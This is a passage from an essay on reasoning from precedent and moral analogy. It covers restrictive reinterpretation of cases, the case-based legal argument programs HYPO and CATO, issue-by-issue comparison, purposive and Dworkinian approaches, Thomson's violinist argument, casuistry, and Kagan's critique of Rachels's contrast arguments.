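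Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The court replaces the stated reason with one that has more conditions, so the precedent covers fewer cases. In an example from English law, precedents protected employers from claims by workers injured by a fellow employee. The House of Lords reinterpreted them as applying only where the two employees were engaged in the same activity.

The practice has two formal limits. The new reason must include everything in the old one, so a court can't reread the crocodile case as a decision about leashes. It must also consist of factors that were present in the earlier case. If the crocodile's owner warned the airline, a later court can't say that he lost partly because he failed to give notice.

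Within these limits, a court can even put every factor that favoured the winner into the reason. Karl Llewellyn, one of the American legal realists, who doubted how far rules explain judges' decisions, described a court doing this by invoking the principle that no judge has power to decide what is not before him, and ending by "confining the case to its particular facts". Lord Denning did this to the paint-shop decision.

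If courts may do this to every precedent, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. In the precedent counted earlier, with the facts {p1, p2, d1}, the court gave {p1} as its reason, and this forced the outcome in 8 situations. If a later court enlarges the reason to {p1, p2}, the precedent forces the outcome only in the situations that contain both p1 and p2 and no defence factor beyond d1. These are the same 4 situations in which the result model forces the outcome. The same holds for any consistent case base, because once the reason includes all the winner's factors, a new case contains the reason and adds no factor for the loser exactly when it is at least as strong for the winner as the precedent.

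The collapse matters because the reason model is supposed to explain why a judge's stated reasons bind later judges, and it cannot do so if those judges are free to rewrite the reasons.

### Horty's rejection and the missing leash

Horty calls restrictive reinterpretation "negative distinguishing" and regards it as implied overruling rather than distinguishing. Ordinary distinguishing adds rankings to a case base without removing any, but restrictive reinterpretation removes some. The second airline case originally ranked assistance alone above risk. After the reinterpretation, it ranks only assistance and restraint together above risk, so the original ranking is gone even though the second court stated it clearly.

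Other writers are less strict. Mullins reports that Lamond calls reliance on a fact missing from the new case the "second common way" of distinguishing. Lamond thinks it doesn't matter for most purposes whether lawyers call this distinguishing or reinterpreting. Richard Re, who has studied the US Supreme Court, accepts a narrow reading if the precedent is ambiguous. If the precedent is clear, he treats a narrow reading as a partial overruling, which needs a special justification.

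One might try to avoid the dispute by treating the missing leash as a separate factor, "the dog was not restrained", which favours the airline. The earlier case lacked this factor, so the court could distinguish it in the ordinary way without rewriting anything. This seems natural enough for a loose dog in an aeroplane cabin.

It works less well as a general method. A court may have no evidence about whether a dog was on a leash. To find that it wasn't, the court would have to assume that whatever nobody has established is false, which is reasonable for some facts and not for others. The absence of a factor may also be neutral. In a trade secrets dispute, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

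Negated factors may not save the reason model. Gabriel Broughton has shown that one very plausible way of adding them makes it collapse into the result model again. The six-factor example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the absence of each of p1, p2 and p3 counts as a factor for the defendant. In the situation {p1, d1}, the defendant can now point out that p2 is missing, which the defendant in the precedent could not do. A court may distinguish the precedent on that ground in this and every other situation without p2, so the number of forced situations again falls from 8 to 4.

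### Mullins's defence

Mullins agrees with Horty that restrictive reinterpretation is a kind of overruling, but thinks it is a limited kind. Complete overruling removes all of a case's rankings, but if a court rereads the assistance-dog case, the facts and outcome are unchanged and the case still ranks assistance and restraint together above risk. Mullins also proves that a permissible rereading can't make a consistent case base inconsistent, because it only removes rankings.

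If the practice is a form of overruling, there is good reason to reserve it for courts that have the power to overrule. A trial judge would then have to find for the passenger with the unrestrained dog, because the stated reason covers her and the airline has nothing new to cite. Only a higher court could add a leash requirement to the precedent. This seems to be the strongest part of the defence, because the collapse would then not affect most judges who apply precedents. But reserving the practice for those courts conflicts with the view of the English writers on precedent, who treat restriction as an ordinary power of later courts.

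Mullins also argues that the reason model is still useful at the top of the hierarchy. In the result model, the assistance-dog case doesn't bind a court considering a loose dog, and the court needn't mention it. In the reason model, the precedent covers the loose dog until the court reinterprets it, so the court must at least offer a new reading, which the losing passenger can criticise.

Other cases can make a rereading awkward. Suppose another passenger won with an unrestrained assistance dog for which she had bought a separate ticket, and the court again gave assistance as its only reason. A judge who wants the airline to win a case with no leash and no ticket could read the leash into the first precedent and the ticket into the second. The formal limits allow this, but it looks opportunistic, especially if the second court said it was applying the first court's ruling.

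Mullins considers a stricter rule under which a court must reread related cases in the same way. For illustration, two cases count as related if they have the same stated reason and share at least one factor for the losing side. The judge then could not read the leash into the first precedent, because the same change would have to fit the second, where the dog had no leash. The more often courts apply a ruling to varied facts, the fewer ways later courts could reread it.

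Mullins ultimately prefers to treat this as a matter of coherence and professional respectability rather than a binding rule. A strict rule would extend a ruling's force beyond the facts of the cases in which courts had applied it, whereas later courts are supposed to treat precedents as correct only on their own facts. This argument is open to question, because the ordinary reason model already gives rulings some force beyond their facts. In the six-factor example, the plaintiff must win {p1, d1}, which is a weaker case for the plaintiff than the one the first court decided. Anyone who accepts that result needs a further reason to object when a line of similar decisions has a similar effect.

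Even if courts may reread precedents without limit, precedents still bind them in some cases. Suppose the next passenger has a restrained assistance dog that is a risk, and has also bought a ticket for it. Her case has every factor that favoured the winner of the first assistance-dog case, and the airline has no factor in its favour that it lacked then. No permissible rereading of that case lets the court find for the airline, so the court would have to overrule the precedent to do so.

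## Choosing between precedents and answering a distinction

When the precedents don't settle a dispute, as with the lawnmower, the court still has to decide it, and each side will cite whichever earlier case helps it. The reason model permits either result, so a judge needs another method to tell which precedent is closer. Programmers who tried to imitate legal argument in the 1980s and 1990s had to spell out such methods exactly, while others looked to the purposes and principles behind the decisions.

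### HYPO: ranking without weights

Kevin Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, described HYPO, a program that argues about trade secrets by citing decided cases. He developed it with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. In American law, a company that made a reasonable effort to keep valuable information secret can sue someone who obtains it by dubious means or uses it knowing it is confidential.

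HYPO compares cases by their "dimensions", which are aspects of a case that can help one side to a greater or lesser degree, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. Trevor Bench-Capon reports in *HYPO'S Legacy* that the program had 33 cases and 13 dimensions, and that a typical case used no more than four or five dimensions.

One precedent ranks as closer than another only if it shares with the new case every dimension that the other shares, and at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions therefore outranks one that shares two only if the two are among the three. Ashley had to decide which dimensions to include, but this rule didn't require him to decide how much each one weighs. Ashley and Rissland (1988), in *Waiting on Weighting*, describe their approach as postponing the weighing of competing factors for as long as possible.

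HYPO then generates an argument in three turns. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) gives an example based on a real case, in which Crown Industries accused Kawneer of copying its hydraulic power pack for automatic doors.

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, as Crown had, and lost.
2. Crown distinguishes *Midland-Ross* because the plaintiff there told 100 outsiders and Crown told only seven. It adds a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff told 6,000 people and still won.
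3. Kawneer replies that the people in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, whereas nobody had made Crown such a promise.

HYPO can also change the facts to show what would help a losing side. If Crown's customers had promised secrecy, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the new case, the disclosures and the promises. *Midland-Ross* would share only the disclosures, so *Data General* would become the closer precedent. The real court relied on *Midland-Ross*, as HYPO did in arguing for Kawneer.

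Often, however, the ranking cannot order two precedents. In *USM v. Marson*, a dispute about the manufacture of rivets, the best precedent for the plaintiff was *Space Aero*, which shared three dimensions with the new case. *Automated Systems*, which the defendant had won, shared only two, but at least one of them was not among *Space Aero*'s three. HYPO therefore ranked neither precedent above the other, and the defendant could cite *Automated Systems* as a counterexample just as close as *Space Aero*.

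This would probably happen often. If the new case has four dimensions, a precedent can share any of 15 non-empty sets of them. These sets form 105 pairs, and in 55 of those pairs neither set contains the other. With five dimensions, it is 285 pairs out of 465. Real precedents won't be spread evenly over these possibilities, but a method that doesn't weigh anything will clearly leave many precedents unranked against each other.

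Lawyers have other ways of breaking a tie. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) lists questions that lawyers ask about a cited case in countries whose law rests mainly on statutes: whether a higher court decided it, whether it is too old or too recent to carry much weight, and whether the decision is final. These questions are useful, but they concern a decision's standing rather than its likeness to the new case, and two precedents may well have the same standing. HYPO doesn't break the tie either. Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of legal argument, points out that the program generated debates but did not compute a winner.

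### CATO: making up for a missing fact

In HYPO's debates, the side that cites a precedent has to answer the other side's distinctions. Ashley's student Vincent Aleven studied how lawyers do this, and in the 1990s he built a program called CATO to teach it to law students. Instead of dimensions, CATO uses 26 factors, which it arranges in a hierarchy. The factors support broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and those concerns support the legal issues in the case.

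A lawyer can use the hierarchy to answer a distinction without denying it. Suppose the plaintiff in a precedent won after making her staff sign confidentiality agreements. The new plaintiff has no such agreements but kept the documents in a safe. The defendant will point to the missing agreements, and the plaintiff can downplay this difference by replying that the safe also shows an effort to keep the secret. If the new plaintiff had done nothing to protect the secret, the defendant could emphasise the difference.

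Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) gave these ideas exact definitions in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* so they could test language models on them.

- A distinction is either a fact that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or a fact that favours the precedent's losing side and is present only in the new case.
- A fact supports a concern or issue through a chain of links, each of which is strong or weak. One weak link makes the whole chain weak.
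- An opposing fact in the same case blocks weak support if it has a strong chain to the same concern. Nothing blocks strong support. Support is effective if nothing blocks it.
- A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports some concern for which the other case (the one without the fact) has no effective support on the same side.
- A lawyer can downplay a distinction if it effectively supports some concern for which the other case has different effective support on the same side.
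- A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two invented companies, each of which sued a former employee for stealing trade secrets. In the precedent, Company B lost because it had no security measures. Company A also had none and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but its employee knew the information was confidential.

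In the precedent, the defendant won. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it is present only in the new case and favours the plaintiff. The waiver is also a difference between the cases, but it is not a distinction because it favours the new defendant and so only makes his case stronger than the earlier defendant's.

The employee's knowledge helps to show that he had notice of confidentiality, which in turn helps to show that he and the company had a confidential relationship. Company B had no evidence of either, so Company A can emphasise the difference. The defendant can't downplay it, because nothing else in the precedent served the same purpose for Company B. The distinction is therefore significant, and Company A can argue that the court should not follow the precedent. It may still lose, because it also has to explain the waiver.

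In the paper's second pair of cases, unlike the first, the difference is not significant, because the defendant can downplay it. The defendant won the precedent although he had used invasive techniques to get the information. In the new case, unlike the precedent, the defendant's product is identical to the plaintiff's. The new plaintiff can emphasise this difference because it suggests that the defendant used the plaintiff's information, and the earlier plaintiff had no evidence of that. But the identical product also helps to show that the defendant acted improperly, and the defendant can reply that the earlier plaintiff lost even though the invasive techniques gave her strong evidence of this. If the invasive techniques had given only weak evidence, a strong opposing fact, such as proof that the earlier defendant did his own research, might have blocked the conclusion that he acted improperly.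 The new defendant could not then have downplayed the difference.

These definitions are stricter than the reason model, which lets a court distinguish a precedent whenever the losing side has any new factor. A trivial fact is easier to dismiss in CATO, because the other side can usually find an equally good one. But the result depends on how broadly the author of the hierarchy describes each concern. Few facts can stand in for the employee's knowledge if the concern is notice of confidentiality, but a bribe could if the concern is whether the defendant behaved badly. With a broad enough concern, any fact in a plaintiff's favour could replace any other, and almost no distinction would be significant. Lawyers had the same difficulty deciding how broadly to describe the ginger beer in *Donoghue*.

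CATO also doesn't measure how good the substitute is. A safe and a signed agreement both show an effort to keep a secret, and a judge may reasonably think the agreement shows much more.

### Comparing one issue at a time

Under the reason model, two precedents that each reject one defence don't bind a court that faces both defences at once. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) argue in *Precedential Constraint* that this is often a mistake, and that courts should compare cases issue by issue.

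One of their examples is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987). Tony Mason, who owned a restaurant in Alabama, claimed that the distillery had taken his recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. In trade secrets law, a plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable, that he kept it secret, and that the defendant either obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship.

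The distillery argued first that other people could have worked out the recipe themselves, and second that Mason had disclosed it in negotiations. In an earlier case, *K and G*, the first defence had failed because the product was unique. In *National Instruments*, the second had failed because the defendant knew that the information was confidential. Likewise, Mason's drink was unique and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential.

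| Issue in *Mason* | For Mason | For the distillery | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | unique product | others could work it out | *K and G*, for the plaintiff |
| Did he keep it secret? | security measures | nothing | not needed |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | the distillery knew it was confidential | disclosure in negotiations | *National Instruments*, for the plaintiff |

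If we compare whole cases, the distillery can distinguish both precedents. *K and G* involved no disclosures in negotiations, and the court in *National Instruments* did not accept that others could work out the information. Neither difference helps the distillery if we compare the cases issue by issue. Whether Mason disclosed his recipe in negotiations doesn't affect whether it was valuable, and whether others could work it out doesn't affect whether the distillery owed him a duty of confidence. Together, the two precedents then settle the case for Mason, who won.

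This is a good answer to the worry that two weak defences may add up to a strong one. They may if they concern the same question. But a plaintiff in a trade secrets case has to win each question separately, so a defence that fails on one question can't help one that fails on another.

Comparing issues also seems closer to what judges do. The court in *Mason* cited three precedents to show that information can be a trade secret even if it isn't absolutely secret or is easy to copy, without considering what else had been in dispute in them. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that an earlier program that divided trade secrets cases into issues could make a prediction in 99.5% of cases, against 73.1% for a system that compared whole cases. These figures include any wrong predictions.

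The method needs a list of issues, which is unusually easy to find in trade secrets law. The programs took theirs from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the American case law. In other areas, a court may have to write the list itself, as the US Supreme Court did in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971) with a three-part test for laws that benefit religion. Such lists don't always last, and in 2022 the Court said it had abandoned the *Lemon* test. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the more finely we divide a case into issues, the more decisions the precedents will settle. The precedents don't determine how finely to divide it, so somebody has to decide.

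Dividing a case also can't help if two precedents conflict on the same issue, as the innkeeper cases and *Carpenter* did in *Adams*.

### Asking what the rule is for

In *Representing Teleological Structure in Case-Based Legal Reasoning* (1993), the law professor Donald Berman and the computer scientist Carole Hafner proposed another way to compare precedents. They argued that programs like HYPO recorded which facts mattered but not the purposes that made those facts matter. Their examples were three old cases about people chasing wild animals they had not yet caught.

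| Case | Plaintiff | Defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707) | lured wild ducks to a pond on his own land and caught them for a living | fired guns to frighten the ducks away | plaintiff |
| *Pierson v. Post* (1805) | was hunting a fox with hounds on waste land | knew of the hunt, but killed the fox and took it | defendant |
| *Young v. Hitchens* (1844) | a fisherman who had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards at sea | a rival fisherman who went in through the gap and took the fish | defendant |

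Suppose we are deciding *Young* and have only the first two cases to guide us. Like Keeble, Young was earning his living, and like Post, he was not on his own land. HYPO's rule would not rank either precedent above the other, because each shares something with *Young* that the other doesn't.

A stated purpose can decide between two equally close precedents. The majority in *Pierson* wanted a clear rule about when a hunter owns an animal, to keep the peace and avoid endless disputes. If the law serves that purpose, the key fact is that neither Post nor Young had the animals in his power, and *Pierson* is the nearer case. But if the law is supposed to protect people who do useful work, it matters more that Young was fishing for a living while Post was out for sport, and *Keeble* is nearer.

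The court in *Young* held that the fisherman didn't yet possess the fish, although he would almost certainly have caught them if his rival had kept away. This fits the first purpose but is hard on the fisherman, who had done nearly all the work.

A third possible purpose, to allow competition but not sabotage, gives the same result as the first for a different reason. Chief Justice Holt said in *Keeble* that the defendant could lawfully have set up his own duck pond nearby, just as anyone may open a new school and draw pupils away from an old one. But he could not stand in the road with a gun and frighten the children off. Although the facts are unchanged, under this purpose *Keeble* is no longer close to *Young*, because Young's rival wanted to catch the fish himself.

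Judges can also disagree about purposes within a single case. Judge Livingston dissented in *Pierson* because he thought foxes were a pest and the law should encourage people to hunt them. He doubted that anyone would get up at dawn and ride all day if a stranger could take the fox at the last moment. He and the majority agreed about what had happened on the waste land, and comparing it with earlier hunts would not have settled their disagreement about the law's purpose.

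Almost two centuries later, the wild-animal cases came up in a dispute about a baseball. In October 2001, Barry Bonds hit his record 73rd home run of the season into the crowd in San Francisco. Alex Popov stopped the ball in his glove, but the crowd knocked him to the ground and he lost it. Patrick Hayashi, whom the crowd had also knocked down, picked it up. Both men claimed the valuable ball. Bench-Capon notes that the fox, the ducks, the pilchards and a whale are all relevantly similar to the baseball, although they look nothing like it, because in each case somebody was pursuing something that nobody yet owned.

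In *Popov v. Hayashi* (2002), Judge Kevin McCarthy held that a fan owns a ball only once he has complete control of it and keeps that control through any accidental bumps. Popov couldn't prove that he would have held on to the ball. The judge's rule resembles the one in *Pierson*, and it favours Hayashi, who was the first to gain complete control. But the judge also didn't want violence to decide who gets a valuable ball. The crowd had attacked Popov before he could complete the catch, much as Hickeringill had driven off the ducks before Keeble could catch them. The comparison with *Keeble* favours Popov, except that Hayashi had not attacked anybody.

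McCarthy gave each man an equal claim and ordered them to sell the ball and divide the money. It sold for $450,000. This was sensible, but it worked only because the two men could share the price. A court usually has to choose a winner. If it explains its choice by a purpose, the losing side can argue about whether the rule serves that purpose, which is a better question than whether a baseball is like a fox. It can deny, for example, that a rule of complete control prevents fights in the stands, and perhaps produce evidence. But if both competing purposes are good, the judge has to go beyond comparing the precedents and decide which purpose matters more.

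### Dworkin on fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin, who thought analogy without theory was blind, accepted that judges have to make such choices. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he asks a judge to look for the principle that best explains and justifies the past decisions taken together. A proposed principle has to fit those decisions, meaning that someone who applied it consistently could have reached them. The fit needn't be perfect, since a few decisions may have been mistakes. If several principles fit well enough, the judge should choose the best one as a matter of political morality, meaning the one that makes the community's law as just as it can be.

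One of Dworkin's main examples is *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the House of Lords decided in 1982. Mrs McLoughlin was at home when a lorry hit her family's car about two miles away. A neighbour told her about the accident and drove her to the hospital, where she learned that her youngest daughter was dead and saw her husband and other children badly injured. She suffered severe shock and a lasting psychiatric illness, and sued those responsible for the accident. English courts had already compensated people who suffered shock because they saw an accident or arrived immediately afterwards, but none of those plaintiffs had heard about the accident at home and seen the victims only at the hospital.

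One possible principle is that nobody should get compensation for a purely emotional injury. This fails the test of fit, because courts had awarded such compensation several times. Another is that people should get it only if they were at the scene. This roughly fits the decisions, but Dworkin rejects it because it gives no reason of justice for drawing the line there. Seeing her children in a hospital rather than at the scene doesn't make a mother's suffering less real or less the driver's fault.

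Two better candidates remain. The first is that careless people should pay for all the injuries, physical or emotional, that they could reasonably have foreseen. The second adds an exception for cases where paying would ruin them out of all proportion to their fault. Both fit the earlier decisions, because none of them involved a ruinous bill. To choose between the two, the judge has to consider how much of the resulting cost a person who was careless for a moment should bear.

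Mrs McLoughlin would probably win under either principle, since hers was a single claim and drivers have to carry insurance. The Lords ruled for her unanimously but gave different reasons. Lord Bridge relied on whether her injury was foreseeable. Lord Wilberforce also wanted limits on who could sue, how near to the accident they had to be, and how they learned of it. The difference mattered after the Hillsborough disaster in 1989, when a crush at a football ground killed 97 people and many relatives saw it on live television. In *Alcock* (1991), the Lords applied limits like Wilberforce's and rejected the claims of ten relatives and friends. Several of them would have had a much stronger case if foreseeability had been the only test.

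The obvious objection is that Dworkin only moves the disagreement to the choice between principles. HYPO leaves the judge to choose between two precedents, and Berman and Hafner leave a choice between two purposes. Dworkin tells the judge to pick the more just of two principles, but judges with different politics will pick differently. They may also disagree about how many past decisions a principle can fail to fit before they must reject it.

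Dworkin replies that the disagreement belongs in political morality. Wilberforce and Bridge disagreed about how much the law should require of careless people, not about whether a hospital is like a roadside. A judge who hides this disagreement behind a comparison of the facts has still taken a side in it. Dworkin does not think disagreement proves that there is no better answer, since people also disagree about justice outside the courts and still give one another reasons. The test of fit also stops judges from simply enacting their own views. A judge who thinks the law should never compensate emotional injury cannot decide *McLoughlin* on that basis, because too many past decisions are inconsistent with it.

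Dworkin's account of what the judges were arguing about is convincing, but it is less useful for predicting what they will decide. Precedent is supposed to let people plan without knowing which judge they will get. Under Dworkin's method, however, when several principles fit the earlier cases, each judge must rely on the convictions on which she and her colleagues differ. A lawyer advising a Hillsborough family in 1990 could have read every earlier case on nervous shock and still have wanted to know whether the Lords hearing the appeal were more likely to think like Lord Bridge or Lord Wilberforce.

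## Moral analogies and reasons that change with context

Moral philosophers distinguish cases too, and the best-known example comes from the argument about abortion.

### The violinist

When the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published *A Defense of Abortion* in 1971, most opponents of abortion put their effort into showing that a fetus is a person. Thomson grants this for the sake of argument and examines the reasoning that follows: every person has a right to life, this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body, and so abortion is wrong.

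Thomson then asks the reader to imagine waking up in bed back to back with an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and only you have the right blood type to help, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and connected his circulation to your kidneys. If you stay for nine months he will recover, and if you unplug yourself he will die. It would be very kind to stay, but Thomson doubts that you have to. If he needed you for nine years, or for the rest of your life, most people would be outraged to hear that his right to life outweighs your right to decide what happens to your body.

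The story is both a counterexample to the argument and an analogy for pregnancy. It is a counterexample because the violinist is a person with a right to life and you may apparently unplug him anyway. For this purpose it doesn't have to resemble pregnancy in any other respect. Boonin (1997) describes Thomson's principal argument as an analogy, in which a woman who carries a pregnancy to term is like someone who generously provides, at considerable burden to herself, what another person needs but has no right to. Differences between the two situations may weaken the analogy, but a defender of the original argument still has to add a premise saying why one of them matters.

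Critics usually rely on three differences. The first is responsibility, since you did nothing to make the violinist depend on you, whereas a woman who has sex knows that she may become pregnant. Thomson replies that this objection doesn't cover pregnancies due to rape, and then tests it with more stories. If you open a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, you are partly responsible for his presence, but he has no right to stay. He would still have no right to stay if you had fitted bars and he got in through a defective one, and neither would an innocent person who blundered in. For a closer parallel to contraception, Thomson imagines that people grow from seeds that drift about like pollen. You fit the finest mesh screens you can buy, but one has a flaw, and a seed takes root in your carpet. Thomson thinks the person who grows from it has no right to your house, even though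 you could have lived with bare floors or sealed windows.

A critic can change this story too. If you knew it was seed season and left the windows wide open because you liked the breeze, refusing to let the seedling stay is harder to defend. Thomson concedes that responsibility may give some fetuses a right to their mothers' bodies, but she does not settle which ones. Later defenders of her argument distinguish being responsible for someone's existence from being responsible for his need. Suppose that years ago you were the violinist's doctor and saved his life with the only drug available, knowing that it would eventually ruin his kidneys. You are the reason he is alive to need your kidneys, but few people would say you owe him their use.

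The second difference is between killing and letting die. Thomson accepts that unplugging the violinist kills him, and changes the story so that the strain on your kidneys will kill you within the month. You may surely unplug yourself then, so it can't always be wrong to kill an innocent person directly. A critic could allow this exception and still object to the method, because unplugging withdraws support while some abortions destroy the fetus's body. Thomson claims only a right to detach yourself, not a right to slit the violinist's throat if he survives. To test whether the method matters, we could suppose that the tubes won't come out while he is alive, so you would have to poison him first. Anyone who would unplug him in the original case but wouldn't poison him in this one thinks the method matters.

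Finally, the violinist is a stranger, whereas the fetus is the woman's own offspring. Thomson answers that nobody has a special responsibility for another person without having taken it on, explicitly or implicitly. Parents who take a newborn home have taken on that responsibility, and can't abandon the child later because it is a burden. We can test this by imagining that the violinist is the adult son of the man he is plugged into, a sperm donor who has never met him. If the donor may unplug himself, the biological relation alone doesn't create the duty.

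Thomson also varies how much the violinist needs from you. If he needed your kidneys for only an hour, at no risk to your health, she thinks refusing would be indecent but not unjust, because whether he has a right to use them can't depend on how easy he is to help. Similarly, a boy who won't share his own box of chocolates with his little brother is mean, but he hasn't taken anything that belongs to his brother. Thomson's view therefore gives different answers for different pregnancies. A frightened fourteen-year-old, pregnant due to rape, may of course have an abortion, but it would be indecent for a woman in her seventh month to have one just to avoid postponing a trip abroad.

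As with the friend's diary, the first verdict can be revised. Someone who is sure that abortion is wrong, and who can't find a relevant difference between the two cases, may decide that you have to stay connected to the violinist after all.

### Casuistry

Casuists settle moral questions by comparing them with cases on which people already agree. The method flourished among Catholic moralists in the sixteenth century, but Pascal's mockery in the seventeenth made "casuistry" a word for clever excuses. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore the method's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s Jonsen had sat on an American commission on research with human subjects, and Toulmin had advised it. They noticed that the commission's members often agreed about which experiments were acceptable but gave different principles to explain why. Sunstein later called this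 kind of agreement incompletely theorized.

The casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes the verdict, and groups other cases of the same type around it. She then changes the circumstances a little at a time until the verdict becomes doubtful. Usury is one of the book's main examples. The paradigm was a man who lent to a hungry neighbour and demanded back more than he lent, which everybody condemned. A merchant who had to give up a profitable purchase to make a loan, however, seemed entitled to compensation. An investor in a trading voyage shared the risk of shipwreck, so his profit seemed different from either lender's. Many casuists therefore came to accept moderate interest on business loans, while still condemning those who profited from a neighbour's hunger.

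Jonsen named these steps in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. "Taxonomy" is placing a case in a series that leads back to a paradigm. "Kinetics" is the way one case moves others, so that unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. The business loan, for example, began as an exception to the rule about usury, but most people today would start with it to explain what a loan is.

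The bioethicist John Arras objected in *Getting Down to Cases* (1991), later a chapter of *Methods in bioethics* (2017), that casuists rely on an unstated theory when they choose a paradigm. For example, a casuist who compares commercial surrogacy, in which a couple pays a woman to bear a child for them, to the sale of babies will be inclined to condemn it, while one who compares it to paid egg donation will be inclined to allow it. Each has already taken a view about whether the money buys a child or a service. The objection resembles the dilemma about principles that Alexander and Sherwin put to lawyers, but it is probably more serious for casuists, because the old Catholic moralists shared a theology and a Church, and the members of a modern hospital's ethics committee may share neither.

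Casuists can reply that they never promised to do without theory. The maxims people cite in a paradigm, such as "don't profit from need", are part of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* also takes a middle position, which it calls "theory modest" bioethics. This seems a fair description of what Jonsen and Toulmin do, but anyone who accepts it must also accept Arras's point that casuists need something besides the paradigms themselves to choose which one to use.

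A more useful reply is to start from two paradigms with opposite verdicts. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* considers five objections and concludes that four fail against Jonsen's approach, while none succeeds against a method that compares the doubtful case with two or more paradigms. For surrogacy, we would ask whether a given contract is closer to selling a baby or to donating an egg. A contract that pays the woman monthly and lets her keep the child if she changes her mind is close to donation. One that pays her only when she hands over the baby is close to a sale. The two casuists who began from different paradigms can agree about both contracts. They may still disagree about a contract that pays on delivery but lets her withdraw, because they must decide whether the timing of the payment matters more than her freedom to change her mind.

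### Rachels's two drownings

Thomson and the casuists change one fact in a case and ask whether the verdict changes. The philosopher James Rachels used this method in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) to attack the doctrine, which most doctors accepted, that a doctor may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one.

In Rachels's first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, Jones has the same motive and enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The only important difference is that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die. If killing were worse in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith. Rachels thinks he did not,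 and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally. He infers that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for the same reasons.

Rachels later expanded the argument in a book chapter, also called *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, and compared the argument to a school experiment. To find out whether air affects burning, we put one candle under a glass jar, leave a similar one outside, and watch the first go out.

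In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan called arguments of this form contrast arguments and denied that they prove what people use them to prove. If both candles in the experiment are soaking wet, for example, neither will light, and a careless child could conclude that air makes no difference to burning. That result is correct for wet candles, but we can't apply it to dry ones. To generalize from one pair of cases to all pairs, we have to assume that a feature makes the same contribution wherever it appears, as if an act's moral value were a sum of fixed amounts.

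Suppose instead that killing a stranger always has a badness of 10, while letting one die has a badness of 10 − c, where c is the size of the sacrifice needed to rescue them. Jones had only to lift the boy's head out of the water, so c is 0, and what he did is exactly as bad as what Smith did. Now take a man who lets a stranger drown because he would lose his leg in the rescue, and set c at 7. His act has a badness of 3, but drowning a stranger to save his leg would still have a badness of 10. Nobody has to accept this formula, but it fits our reaction to Smith and Jones and still makes the difference between killing and letting die matter a great deal in other cases.

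Rachels may still be right about euthanasia, since he also has arguments that don't depend on the drownings. For example, he argues that a patient who dies slowly without treatment may suffer more than one who receives an injection. But the drownings can't settle the medical question alone, because something in the medical case, such as the patient's request, may make the difference between killing and letting die matter. Patients have a right to refuse a ventilator, but it is much less clear that they have a right to demand an injection. Rachels could answer that the patient's wishes matter here and the distinction doesn't, as he says when a family prefers to let a comatose relative die. But if the same request is a stronger reason to stop treatment than to give an injection, the wishes and the distinction interact, and we can't measure the effect of either by holding the other fixed.

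The same problem affects Thomson's method. The burglar story tests responsibility without biological parenthood, and the sperm donor's story tests parenthood with hardly any responsibility for the need. A critic can accept both verdicts and say that responsibility and parenthood matter in combination. A story that included every difference would no longer be an analogy, because it would be about pregnancy itself.

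Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks Kagan's fallacy applies only to a crude kind of adding. Brown's example is Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. A contrast argument would refute this view, since the difference between happiness and unhappiness is the same in both pairs and so should have the same effect. But the argument depends on the rule that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. Since "X and X" is equivalent to X, this rule implies that the value of anything is twice itself, and therefore zero.

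The mistake is to count the overlap between two statements twice. Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of X only the part of Y that X doesn't already contain:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

By this rule, adding "happy" to "virtuous" contributes the value of "either not virtuous or happy", whereas adding it to "vicious" contributes the value of "either virtuous or happy". These statements can have different values, so Kant's view survives, as does almost any other ranking of complete situations. In Brown's terms, additivity is harmless once we define it properly, but it no longer supports contrast arguments.

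Courts decide complete situations too, so Adams's victory doesn't show how much a lock would count for on a train.

### The stolen book

In the formula about drowning, the importance of killing varies, but killing never counts in favour of an act. Jonathan Dancy, who has done more than anyone to develop the idea, goes further and holds that context can also change whether a consideration counts for or against an act. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you. But suppose I discover that you stole it from the library. Dancy says I then have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a weaker reason than I have to return it to the library.

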